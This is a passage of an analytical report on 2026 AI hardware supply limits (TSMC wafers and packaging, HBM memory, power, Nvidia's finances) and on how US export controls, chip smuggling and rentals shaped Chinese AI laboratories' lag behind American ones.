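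AI chipmakers are running out of other customers to outbid for TSMC's most advanced wafers. The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026) reports SemiAnalysis's forecast for N3, the 3-nanometer process that Rubin, recent TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350 series all use. AI takes just under 60 percent of N3 wafers in 2026 and should take 86 percent in 2027. Taking every remaining wafer would therefore increase AI chipmakers' supply by about two thirds in 2026, but by only about a sixth in 2027.

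TSMC expects its sales to grow by 44 percent in 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Computing power can grow faster, at 2.5-fold a year, partly because AI chips have displaced other products and newer designs do more arithmetic per wafer. Once AI has nearly all of TSMC's N3 capacity, further growth will have to come from new factories and better designs.

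SemiAnalysis expects demand for N3, TSMC's 3-nanometer process, to exceed its normal capacity in the second half of 2026, and expects TSMC to make up part of the difference by moving some production steps to other factories. It doubts that TSMC can fully meet demand for at least two years. According to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, TSMC said at its October 2026 investor conference that it expects volume production of 3-nanometer wafers to begin at its second Arizona factory in the third quarter of 2027, at an additional factory in Tainan in the first half of 2028, and at its second factory in Japan during 2028. TSMC also expects to more than double its 2-nanometer output in 2027.

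Demand may grow as fast as supply. 聯合新聞網's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估* reports an investment firm's forecast that TSMC's shortfall will widen to 15 to 20 percent in 2027, mainly because AI agents need more ordinary server processors as well as accelerators. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) quotes TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as saying he cannot tell whether the gap will widen or narrow, because customers keep raising their orders while the company expands.

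### Packaging

TSMC then has to join the compute dies to their memory, a step called packaging. Its method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), places the dies and the HBM stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. Epoch AI considers packaging to have been the tightest constraint on chip supply from late 2024 to early 2025. TSMC eased the shortage by expanding its CoWoS capacity from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later.

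The relief was partial. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) quoted Wei calling CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July 2026. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that it was still short in September. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so outsiders have to estimate it. The estimates below come from *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* (Tom's Hardware), *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026), *TSMC CoWoS* (TecnoAndroid, 2026) and the investment firm's forecast.

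| Estimate of CoWoS wafers per month | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware, citing TrendForce | over 106,000 | 227,000 | – |
| Chen | – | at least 200,000 | – |
| TecnoAndroid, citing Taiwanese press | 130,000 at year-end | – | 260,000 at year-end |
| Investment firm | – | 180,000 at year-end | 220,000 at year-end |

Even the lowest estimate for 2027 is about two and a half times the capacity at the end of 2025. But TSMC can install new lines only as fast as it gets the machines, and Tom's Hardware reports that machines that used to arrive in three to six months now take up to eight. TSMC has reportedly stopped haggling over prices so that they arrive on time.

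Packaging limits the number of AI chips far more than it raises their cost. TSMC is reportedly considering raising packaging prices by 20 percent, but Epoch AI estimates that packaging made up about 15 percent of the component cost of AI chips in late 2025, so the increase would add only about 3 percent to the total component cost.

Better chips can take longer to test. Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long as Hopper, and Rubin may take up to seven times as long. Nvidia and its suppliers therefore need several times as much test equipment to ship the same number of chips.

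### Memory

Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in large quantities. Epoch AI thinks HBM has been the main bottleneck since 2025 and expects it to remain so through 2027. All three makers have effectively sold out, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and the lithography machines in them.

SK Hynix expects the wider memory shortage to last through 2030 (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, thinks 2027 will be the worst year for supply in the industry's history (TechCentral, 2026, *More bad news for memory prices*). The bank UBS is less pessimistic and expects a shortage of DRAM until at least the second quarter of 2028.

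SK Hynix has an interest in predicting scarcity, because customers who expect a long shortage will sign long contracts at high prices. It kept about 80 percent of its revenue as operating profit in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nexithon Technologies' *SK hynix sold out its memory through 2029* (2026). The contracts are better evidence than the forecast. Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026) reports that long-term agreements already cover more than half of the company's capacity for 2027 and 2028.

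Nexithon Technologies, a less established source, adds that customers have asked for more than twice as much HBM as SK Hynix can ship. That probably overstates the shortfall, because buyers who expect to receive only part of an order have a reason to ask for more than they need, and some may have placed the same order with several suppliers.

Memory makers are expanding capacity more slowly than demand for computing is growing. South Korea plans to double its memory production capacity within five years, or about 15 percent growth a year. HBM output can grow faster because makers can shift wafers from ordinary memory, but The Decoder reports that HBM needs about three times as much wafer capacity as standard DRAM and that the ratio could approach four with Rubin's HBM4. At four, the same wafers would yield a quarter less HBM than at three.

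The shortage may already have led Nvidia to lower the memory bandwidth of its Rubin chip by 13 percent. The lower requirement let Nvidia accept HBM stacks that would have failed the stricter one. Nexithon Technologies interprets the change as a way to qualify more memory, which would mean Nvidia made the cut to ship more chips.

### Servers, buildings and power

Finished chips go into servers and racks, which also need circuit boards, network equipment, and ordinary processors and memory. Judging by Nvidia's output of Rubin racks, cost seems to be a bigger problem for server makers than assembly. Futurum's *NVIDIA Q2 FY 2027* reports that customers have received notice of price increases above 15 percent on some AI servers because of memory costs.

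The racks then need a building with a high-voltage connection. In FactSet's August transcript, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Nvidia puts its revenue opportunity at about $25 billion for each gigawatt of Blackwell systems and $40 billion for each gigawatt of Rubin. Of its $107.6 billion in data center revenue in the quarter that ended in October 2026, nearly $20 billion came from Rubin. At those rates, the quarter's sales needed about 4 gigawatts of new capacity, including half a gigawatt for Rubin. The real figure is probably higher, because few customers buy everything that Nvidia could sell them.

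For comparison, Nvidia expects specialist AI cloud companies to have a total of 8 gigawatts by the end of 2026, up from about 3 a year earlier. The Ohio campus that OpenAI will lease should initially support 4.25 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, slightly more than Nvidia sells in one quarter.

Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, so a company that wants one in late 2028 has to start around now. Each site needs its own land, permits and grid connection or power plant, so there is no single date when electricity limits will ease, as there is for chips when a new TSMC factory opens.

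Although AI chips have become more efficient, each dollar spent on them still requires roughly the same amount of power, because computing per watt and computing per dollar have improved at similar rates, according to Epoch AI. Companies that double their spending therefore need about twice as much new electricity. Rubin may be an exception. By Nvidia's figures, $100 billion of Blackwell systems requires 4 gigawatts, while $100 billion of Rubin systems requires only 2.5. Rubin would reduce electricity use for a given budget mainly because the systems cost more per gigawatt.

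### Nvidia's commitments and margins

Nvidia's accounts show that it takes the shortage seriously. The table below lists the amounts it has promised to pay suppliers for components and manufacturing capacity, according to Tom's Hardware.

| End of quarter | Supply commitments | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | $119 billion | – |
| July 2026 | $279 billion | $160 billion |
| October 2026 | $390 billion | $111 billion |

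Nvidia attributes the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts, and Futurum gives the same explanation for the previous increase. The Tom's Hardware headline *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* refers to the total committed by July. However, $160 billion is also the quarter's entire increase, so the headline may have counted all of that increase as memory.

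Nvidia expects to pay $203 billion of the $390 billion in its fiscal year 2028, which runs from late January 2027 to January 2028. Its products cost about $29 billion to make in the October quarter, so the payments would cover nearly seven quarters at that rate. Nvidia must be planning to make many more chips, to pay much more for each component, or both, but the dollar amounts aren't enough to tell which. They do show that Nvidia expects to sell far more than it does now, which suggests it thinks its newest chips are worth buying.

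In August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, called the company's forecast of about 70 percent revenue growth in fiscal 2028 "a supply-constrained outlook". She said that customers' forecasts pointed to growth "doubling", which probably means that revenue would double if Nvidia could fill every order. In that case, Nvidia expected to meet about 85 percent of demand, a shortfall of about 15 percent, which is close to the 15 to 20 percent shortfall forecast for TSMC. Nvidia said in August that it expected supply to remain a bottleneck at least through the end of fiscal 2028. It has since raised its growth forecast to 75 percent, partly because it expects to secure more manufacturing capacity.

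Nvidia's profit margins also point to rising costs. It reported a gross margin of 74.8 percent for the October quarter and forecasts 71 to 72 percent for the next one. Its costs per dollar of revenue would therefore rise from about 25 cents to 28 or 29, an increase of 11 to 15 percent. Nvidia is absorbing the increase to honor prices it has already agreed with customers. New prices take effect in early 2027, but it expects its margin to recover only to 72 or 73 percent.

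### Could expensive memory cancel the gains?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from 52 percent of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63 percent (uncertainty range 54 to 73 percent) in late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Because of Nvidia's large markup, its production costs are about a quarter of the price of its chips. If components account for all of those costs, HBM accounts for about 16 percent of the price.

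The effect of more expensive HBM therefore depends on whether Nvidia adds only the extra cost to its prices or raises them further to keep the same percentage margin.

| Rise in the price of HBM | Chip price rises if Nvidia adds only the extra cost | Chip price rises if Nvidia keeps its percentage margin |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8% | 32% |
| 100% | 16% | 63% |
| 200% | 32% | 126% |

Chip prices would have to be 49 percent higher than otherwise to cancel one year of the recent 49 percent growth in performance per dollar. For that to happen, HBM prices would have to quadruple in the first case but rise only 78 percent in the second. Nvidia's forecast margins suggest that it will pass on much of the increase, but not enough to restore its old margin. If chip prices rose by 15 percent, as some server prices have, the year's gain in performance per dollar would fall from 49 to about 30 percent.

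Rubin's design offers some protection against rising memory prices. It has the same 288 GB of HBM as the GB300 but 3.5 times the FP8 speed, so HBM would have to cost 3.5 times as much per gigabyte before memory cost more per unit of FP8 arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, Rubin is only 1.6 times as fast, so a 60 percent price increase would be enough.

Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt gives a rough estimate of the price of whole systems. It rises by a factor of 1.6 from Blackwell to Rubin, while a Rubin rack does about 2.2 times as much FP8 arithmetic per watt as a GB200 rack. Over the nearly two years between the launches, FP8 arithmetic per dollar would therefore rise by about 38 percent, while 16-bit arithmetic per dollar would fall by about 38 percent.

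But this method probably underestimates progress, because Nvidia supplies more of the data center with each generation, and its Rubin figure also includes new processors and additional chips for fast inference. From Hopper to Blackwell, the same calculation gives a gain of only about 8 percent in FP8, whereas the calculation using chip prices alone gave 76 percent.

Memory costs will therefore probably slow the growth in performance per dollar from 2026 on, and they could reverse it for laboratories that still depend on 16-bit arithmetic. If Dettmers's prediction about performance per dollar comes true during a memory shortage, anyone attributing it to physical limits on moving data will first need to check HBM prices, because a shortage, unlike a physical limit, can end when factories open.

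### Which limit is tightest?

The way Nvidia now helps its customers is part of the evidence that electricity supply is a constraint. Nvidia's Colette Kress told investors that support for "land, power, shell", meaning a site, its electricity connection and the building, would probably be one of the company's top priorities, according to Observer's *Nvidia’s Colette Kress Signals the End of No-Strings A.I. Financing* (2026). By October, Nvidia could owe up to $118 billion under guarantees for such infrastructure, which require it to pay if a partner can't.

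In 2026, however, components seem to have been scarcer than buildings. Nvidia says that demand exceeds supply and that clouds are using all of its chips they have. If electricity had been the tightest limit, Nvidia should have had trouble finding customers with room for its chips. This evidence isn't conclusive, because companies may buy chips before their buildings are ready, and a backlog of uninstalled chips would not show up in Nvidia's sales. Nvidia's guarantees also suggest that smaller cloud companies struggle to finance sites, which is a different problem from a lack of power plants.

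Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a laboratory's computing power adds about a year to the time between planning and use, because larger projects require slower kinds of construction.

| What a laboratory needs | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | almost none |
| Its own GPUs | about 6 months |
| A data center | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
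| A major upgrade to a chip factory | about 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

If the trend at the time had continued, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this to around 2035.

A long lead time does not slow growth by itself, since companies can order the next project before the last one is finished. The argument depends on investors waiting to see what one increase earns before they pay for the next. So far, many haven't waited. Nvidia has signed contracts with payments due in fiscal 2030 and later, and it expects capital spending by the five largest cloud companies to grow from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027. Lead times can also shrink. Epoch AI notes that xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days, although such projects usually take one to two years.

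The estimate could still prove right over the next several years, and disappointing revenue could quickly make investors more cautious. TechCentral mentions reports that Meta wants to sell spare computing capacity, which is the kind of sign that would worry investors. For now, the evidence best supports memory as the tightest limit, followed closely by advanced wafers and packaging. Electricity could become the tightest limit when new TSMC factories open in 2027 and 2028, because the additional chips will need power.

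### Google faces the same shortages

TSMC makes and packages Google's TPUs, and the same three companies supply their HBM. In the second half of 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used nearly all of the world's HBM. Epoch AI lists Google's Ironwood and Nvidia's B300 among the memory-heavy chips that drove the increase.

Nvidia has the stronger position in this competition. Its share of HBM rose from roughly 45 percent in early 2024 to more than 75 percent in late 2025, and Chen's sources say that Nvidia and Apple still dominate TSMC's advanced production and packaging. Google's orders are also large, and strong demand from TPUs and Amazon's chips led the investment firm to raise its CoWoS forecast for 2027.

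Google also gets less arithmetic from scarce parts than Nvidia does. SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the N3 wafers now going into smartphones could make either 700,000 more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more Ironwood TPUs. At peak FP8 speeds, the Rubins would provide about 1.8 times as much computing power and need 30 percent less HBM. The comparison favors Nvidia because Ironwood is the older design, but Rubin also does about twice as much FP8 arithmetic per gigabyte of HBM as Google's newer TPU 8t. Google doesn't necessarily waste the extra memory, because it is useful in itself for inference.

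More expensive memory could also hurt Google proportionally more than companies that buy from Nvidia. Google pays no Nvidia markup, so HBM makes up a larger share of what it pays for a chip. If the price of HBM doubled, the component cost of an average AI chip would rise by about 63 percent. Nvidia could accept a lower margin to limit the effect on its customers, while Google would have to bear nearly all the increase or pass it on to outside TPU customers.

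Intel's rival method, EMIB-T, may help Google get around the packaging shortage. TecnoAndroid reports that it suits the custom chips that companies such as Google and Amazon design. Taiwanese analysts expect Intel to offer the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. TPUs packaged by Intel would still need HBM and, unless Google also changed foundries, TSMC's wafers.

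## What export restrictions show

Shortages hold back every AI company to some degree, but since October 2022 American export rules have also kept laboratories in China from legally buying the best AI chips. Their American competitors have been able to buy as many as manufacturers would sell them. Comparing the two groups is a kind of natural experiment on how much hardware matters. If Chinese models stay close behind with much worse chips, better chips may matter less to progress than the industry believes.

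The export restrictions are a flawed experiment because Chinese laboratories still got many restricted chips by smuggling them or renting them abroad. Since 2025, the Chinese government has also kept out chips that the US government was willing to let companies sell.

### The rules since 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the export rules. Most of the limits in them are based on Total Processing Performance (TPP).

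| Date | What changed for sales to China |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chips need a license if they score 4,800 TPP or more and also have links of at least 600 GB/s |
| October 2023 | A score of 4,800 is enough by itself, and lower-scoring chips can need a license if they pack a lot of performance into a small area |
| December 2024 | HBM comes under control |
| April 2025 | Nvidia's H20, designed to comply with the 2023 limits, needs a license too |
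| July 2025 | Washington says it will allow H20 sales again |
| January 2026 | BIS reviews applications case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6.5 TB/s of memory bandwidth, including the H200 |
| November 2026 | The rules extend to chips in other countries whose computing power Chinese companies rent |

According to BIS, the October 2023 rules reinforced earlier restrictions on China's ability to buy and make advanced chips. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says the December 2024 rules were meant to delay China's development of advanced AI and its own chip industry.

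By contrast, the United States approved H200 sales to China. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* explains that officials hoped selling an older chip would slow China's push for independence, while Blackwell and Rubin stayed unavailable. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions: shipments to China may not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers, the chips must pass independent tests in the United States, and importing them for those tests incurs a 25 percent tariff.

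The rules may soon become stricter. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defense legislation, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that one bill would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the rules, another would make chipmakers track their chips, and the third would press allies to stop selling chipmaking machines to China. But CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that President Trump has suggested Nvidia could sell Blackwell to China in two or three years, once it is no longer the most advanced chip.

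### How the limits shaped the H800 and H20

The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and exchanges data with other GPUs at 900 GB/s. Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a license only if it exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could avoid the license requirement by slowing only the links between GPUs. It cut them to 400 GB/s and sold the result as the H800, which kept the H100's full speed in AI arithmetic.

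DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 of these chips and designed the model around their slower links. Each token uses eight experts per layer, but DeepSeek limited those experts to at most four servers, so a token crosses the network at most four times per layer instead of eight. Better methods clearly made up for worse hardware here, although the hardware was worse only in link speed.

The 2023 rule removed the condition about links and added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the die area in square millimeters. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit closely within the new limits. It scores 2,368 TPP, just below the 2,400 at which the milder of the rule's two tiers begins. That tier would still have covered the H20 at this lower score if its performance density were 3.2 or more, but it is about 2.9.

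The H20 therefore has about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic throughput. Epoch AI estimates that it provided 0.31 to 0.32 times as much TPP per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price, which implies that an H20 cost about $12,000. But neither limit covered memory. The H20 has 96 GB of memory and reads it at 4 TB/s, compared with 80 GB and 3.35 TB/s for the H100. At the implied price, it provides about 2.5 times as much memory bandwidth per dollar. This makes the H20 poorly suited to training but good for generating text for a few users at a time.

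Chinese companies still bought a lot of H20s. In early 2025, the chip accounted for about 10 percent of the world's spending on AI chips and about 2 percent of the computing power, according to Epoch AI's data. Sales then fell from $4.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to $0.2 billion in the third, even though the US had lifted its ban by then. All the H20s sold since early 2024 equal around 220,000 H100s in computing power, or about 4 percent of what was bought worldwide in the last quarter of 2025.

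### The H200s that mostly did not arrive

Permission to sell the H200 produced few deliveries at first. In February 2026, Nvidia had a license for a small number of chips but had earned nothing from them, and it left Chinese data centers out of its sales forecast, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. By May, Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had yet to deliver any, Engadget reported in *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. On July 14, Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*.

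Beijing was a large part of the reason. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the Chinese government would not let companies buy the chips because it wanted them to invest in domestic ones, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Chinese officials reportedly planned to approve fewer than 200,000 H200s in total, all for training, and wanted companies to use Chinese processors for inference where possible.

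Nvidia's sales of licensed chips to China picked up in the autumn and then stopped. It sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips there in the quarter that ended in October, about 2 percent of its data center revenue. In November it said, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its forecast, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

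Two people quoted in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* said about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting Chinese import approval. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, since that many chips would cost almost $16 billion even at the H100's price of $26,000. Nvidia or its distributors may still own most of them, or the estimate may be too high.

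Prices inside China show how much the companies want these chips. By the end of October, sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times as much as a year earlier, and more than 20 million yuan (about $3 million) for a server with Blackwell chips. Similar servers sell for about $600,000 outside China. These are asking prices from a single source, but they suggest that Chinese laboratories still need good hardware.

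Black-market prices suggest that AI chips are still improving. Sellers ask more than three times as much for a Blackwell server as for an H200 server, and Blackwell is about 2.5 times as fast in FP8. Some of the price difference may reflect the greater risk of selling Blackwell illegally, but buyers would be unlikely to consider such a price if the newer chip were no better.

### Smuggled and rented chips

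Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The lower figure is close to what indictments and investigative reporting document directly. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China.

China would then have had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, between an eighth and a sixth of what was operating worldwide. That is probably less than Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had combined. The H200s waiting in Hong Kong would increase China's total by about 30 percent.

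Renting computing power was easier than smuggling chips and, until recently, apparently legal. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the October 2023 rule banned exports "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not expressly cover a data center in Malaysia that keeps the chips and rents out their computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS guidance that providing computing capacity was not subject to the export rules. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

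Alibaba and ByteDance trained their newest models at least partly in Southeast Asia, according to a Financial Times report summarized by Tom's Hardware. Demand there from Chinese companies grew after Washington restricted exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. The restrictions affected where these companies trained their models more than which chips they used. DeepSeek still trained in China because it had bought a large stock of Nvidia chips before the bans, according to Reuters' account of the same report.

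BIS restricted chip rentals in November 2026 with a rule that it says should keep companies from getting around existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements" (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Data centers that already provide more have 90 days to get a license. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems. It also requires licenses for most chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

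The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is equivalent to about 86 Rubin chips, slightly more than one rack. At 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, 750 H100s would take about eight months to complete a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and about 140 years to complete one of the size Nesov attributes to the largest models of 2026.

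If BIS enforces the rule, most frontier training in rented data centers would end. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). Models released in 2026 can't show the rule's effect because laboratories trained them before it existed.

### Huawei's chips

Huawei's Ascend line, made by the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, is the main domestic alternative. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounted for roughly 6 percent of the AI chips sold worldwide in 2025.

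Estimates of Huawei's output differ. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) cites Kessler's estimate of about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. That looks low next to Epoch AI's figure of 6 percent of the whole market. Nvidia alone sold about 4.5 million chips that year, based on Epoch AI's spending data, so 6 percent of the market must be more than 270,000 chips. Kessler may have counted only the more advanced models.

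A later letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP mentions estimates that Huawei's capacity for its Ascend 910C would rise to "a few million" in 2026. White House officials reportedly relied on these estimates when they decided to allow exports of the H200. They had also concluded that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as a Blackwell NVL72 rack. The committee objects that Huawei reaches such speeds by linking ever more of its weaker chips. If the two systems perform equally, each of the 384 Ascends delivers less than a fifth of the performance of one of Nvidia's 72 GPUs.

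The number of chips may not matter to a user who needs one fast system. Huawei's CloudMatrix has a larger scale-up domain than any system Nvidia sells, so Google is not the only company linking more than 72 chips. But replacing one Blackwell GPU takes more than five Ascends, and each one has to be manufactured and supplied with memory.

Memory may limit Huawei more than anything else. The December 2024 rule restricts China's access to foreign HBM, and Epoch AI says HBM is difficult for China to produce. Nvidia's customers also face a global memory shortage, but they can outbid others for supplies that Huawei cannot legally buy.

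### What DeepSeek V4 ran on

There is much better evidence that DeepSeek can serve its V4 model without Nvidia chips than that it can train the model without them. When DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on April 24, 2026, many people took it as proof that a Chinese laboratory could do without Nvidia.

According to the South China Morning Post, Huawei announced within hours of the model's release that its whole line of Ascend SuperNodes could run V4. TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adds that three other Chinese chip companies, Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads, also supported it that day. Such quick support used to be exclusive to Nvidia.

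Accounts differ on whether DeepSeek trained the model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Fortune (2026) reports that DeepSeek said it had. eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break* (2026) describes a narrower claim in the technical report, that DeepSeek verified its method of spreading experts across chips on both Nvidia's GPUs and Huawei's Ascends. That does not mean it carried out the main training run on either. In May 2026, Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, searched the documentation of its 4,000 most popular models and found that only one notable laboratory, Zhipu AI, had disclosed using Ascends.

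American officials believe DeepSeek used smuggled chips. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) quotes one official as saying in February that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips and would probably remove the technical signs of their use. The Decoder summarizes an earlier report, based on six anonymous sources, that dealers took apart servers in Southeast Asia and rebuilt them in China for DeepSeek. Nvidia said it had no evidence of this.

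Most likely, DeepSeek trained V4 mainly on Nvidia chips and serves it on both Nvidia and Chinese chips, but nobody outside the company can confirm this. V4 is therefore good evidence that Chinese chips can run a strong model. Running a model is easier than training one, because training requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks without errors.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Lag here means the time between a leading model reaching some level of performance and a follower matching it. Epoch AI's 2026 figure for the lag of open models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, is about 4 months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a lag of 4 to 7 months, but it measured only cyber tasks, such as breaking into computer systems.

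Both figures could be too low, because developers can tune a model for well-known tests and American laboratories sometimes wait months to release their best models. Still, a true lag of several years would be surprising.

Chips can matter a good deal even when a laboratory with fewer of them lags by only a few months. If the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, a follower with a fifth as much is always one year behind in compute. It will be less than a year behind in performance, because the follower can also use improved methods. The table is based on the illustrative assumption that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result threefold each year for both laboratories.

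| Follower's training compute, relative to the leader's | Lag if methods never improve | Lag if both use the same improving methods |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 5 months | 3 months |
| One fifth | 12 months | 7 months |
| One tenth | 17 months | 10 months |
| One twentieth | 22 months | 13 months |

Going by the last column, a laboratory with between a fifth and two fifths of the leader's compute, and no unusual skill at economizing on it, would be expected to lag by 4 to 7 months. Large Chinese companies may well be in that range. If one of them controlled a fifth of China's computing power, it would have about 400,000 H100-equivalents, compared with an average of 800,000 to 1.6 million each for Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. This comparison is rough because it uses total computing power as a stand-in for the compute used in training runs and leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

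### Why the lag is short

The case for algorithms starts with DeepSeek, whose engineers used more efficient methods to train a strong model on chips that Nvidia had deliberately slowed. Laboratories with plenty of computing power have less reason to look for such methods, so the restrictions may have encouraged the search. *Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the restrictions had a similar effect on hardware, leading China to speed up its efforts to make its own chips.

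But DeepSeek published its methods, so American laboratories can use them too. A new method brings the follower closer to the leader only until the leader copies it, which takes months. After that, both are more efficient and the gap is the same as before. To close the gap through algorithms, Chinese laboratories would need to repeatedly find better methods than their competitors and keep them secret, but most publish both their methods and their models.

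The lag is short partly because developers keep training frontier models on older chips. According to Epoch AI, the last frontier model to use a given leading chip typically comes out 3.9 years after the chip's release. Nesov claims that the H100 was still one of the main chips behind the largest models of 2026. If so, a Chinese laboratory with H800s from 2023, or with smuggled or rented H100s, was using the same generation of hardware for the same work, but with fewer chips. The restrictions on Blackwell should affect pretraining mainly from 2027.

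Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one, also helps followers. TechRadar describes it as a way around the export rules because someone else has already paid for the expensive part. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of exploiting its models (McMullan, 2026, *New Advances in AI Models Bring Fresh Accusations of Chinese Theft*). How much such copying contributes is unknown. A laboratory that relied on it completely could follow closely with little hardware, but it could never take the lead, and its progress would slow whenever progress in the models it copied slowed.

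Test scores also don't reflect much of the harm caused by a chip shortage. Testing a model takes only a few runs, but serving it to hundreds of millions of people takes an enormous number of chips. A company short of chips will usually protect its training runs and give its users slower answers or stricter limits. Beijing reportedly plans to prioritize training in the same way, using H200s for training and domestic chips for inference.

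Chinese companies are looking for more chips to serve users. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that the export rules allow, at a combined list price above $35 billion. That is nearly twice what Chinese buyers spent on H20s in 2024 and 2025 together. These companies would have little reason to order so many if algorithms had removed the need for hardware.

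The short lag is therefore better evidence that followers can catch up cheaply than that hardware does not matter. Algorithms help Chinese laboratories, as they help everyone, but access to older, smuggled and rented chips seems enough to explain most of why the lag is short.

### A restricted buyer is not a stalled industry

Chinese laboratories could not freely buy chips that others were using, but they could learn from those with better equipment. A Chinese laboratory can read papers based on experiments it lacked the chips to run, distill models it could not have trained, and avoid directions that American companies have already found useless. If chips stopped improving everywhere, the leaders would have no better-equipped laboratory to learn from, so the 4-month lag does not show how much they would slow down.

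The restrictions changed the number of chips Chinese companies could buy as well as their quality. H20s gave these companies less computing power per chip and per dollar, and after April 2025 they could get hardly any new ones. If chip progress stalled, companies could still buy as many of the existing chips as factories could make. Nobody can separate the effects of quantity and quality by looking only at the lag, and the Chinese government's own import limits make it harder to attribute any slowdown to American law.

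Export restrictions also don't help compare TPUs with GPUs, because TPP limits apply to any chip above the threshold, whoever designs it, and the Chinese laboratories in these reports used Nvidia's or Huawei's hardware. A better test of whether newer chips matter will come in 2027 and 2028, when American laboratories release models pretrained on Blackwell. If the lag then grows well beyond 7 months while Chinese laboratories remain on Hopper and Ascend, the newer chips will probably be part of the reason. If the lag stays the same, the most likely explanations will be smuggling, distillation and methods that need less hardware, and outsiders will have to find out which of these was responsible.

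## How far better algorithms can stand in for better hardware

If chips stopped improving, laboratories could try to make up for the loss with better algorithms. Better chips account for between a quarter and somewhat more than a third of the growth in training compute. Whether algorithms could replace that contribution depends on how quickly they improve and on how much computing power it takes to discover and use them.

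### Testing which input is the constraint

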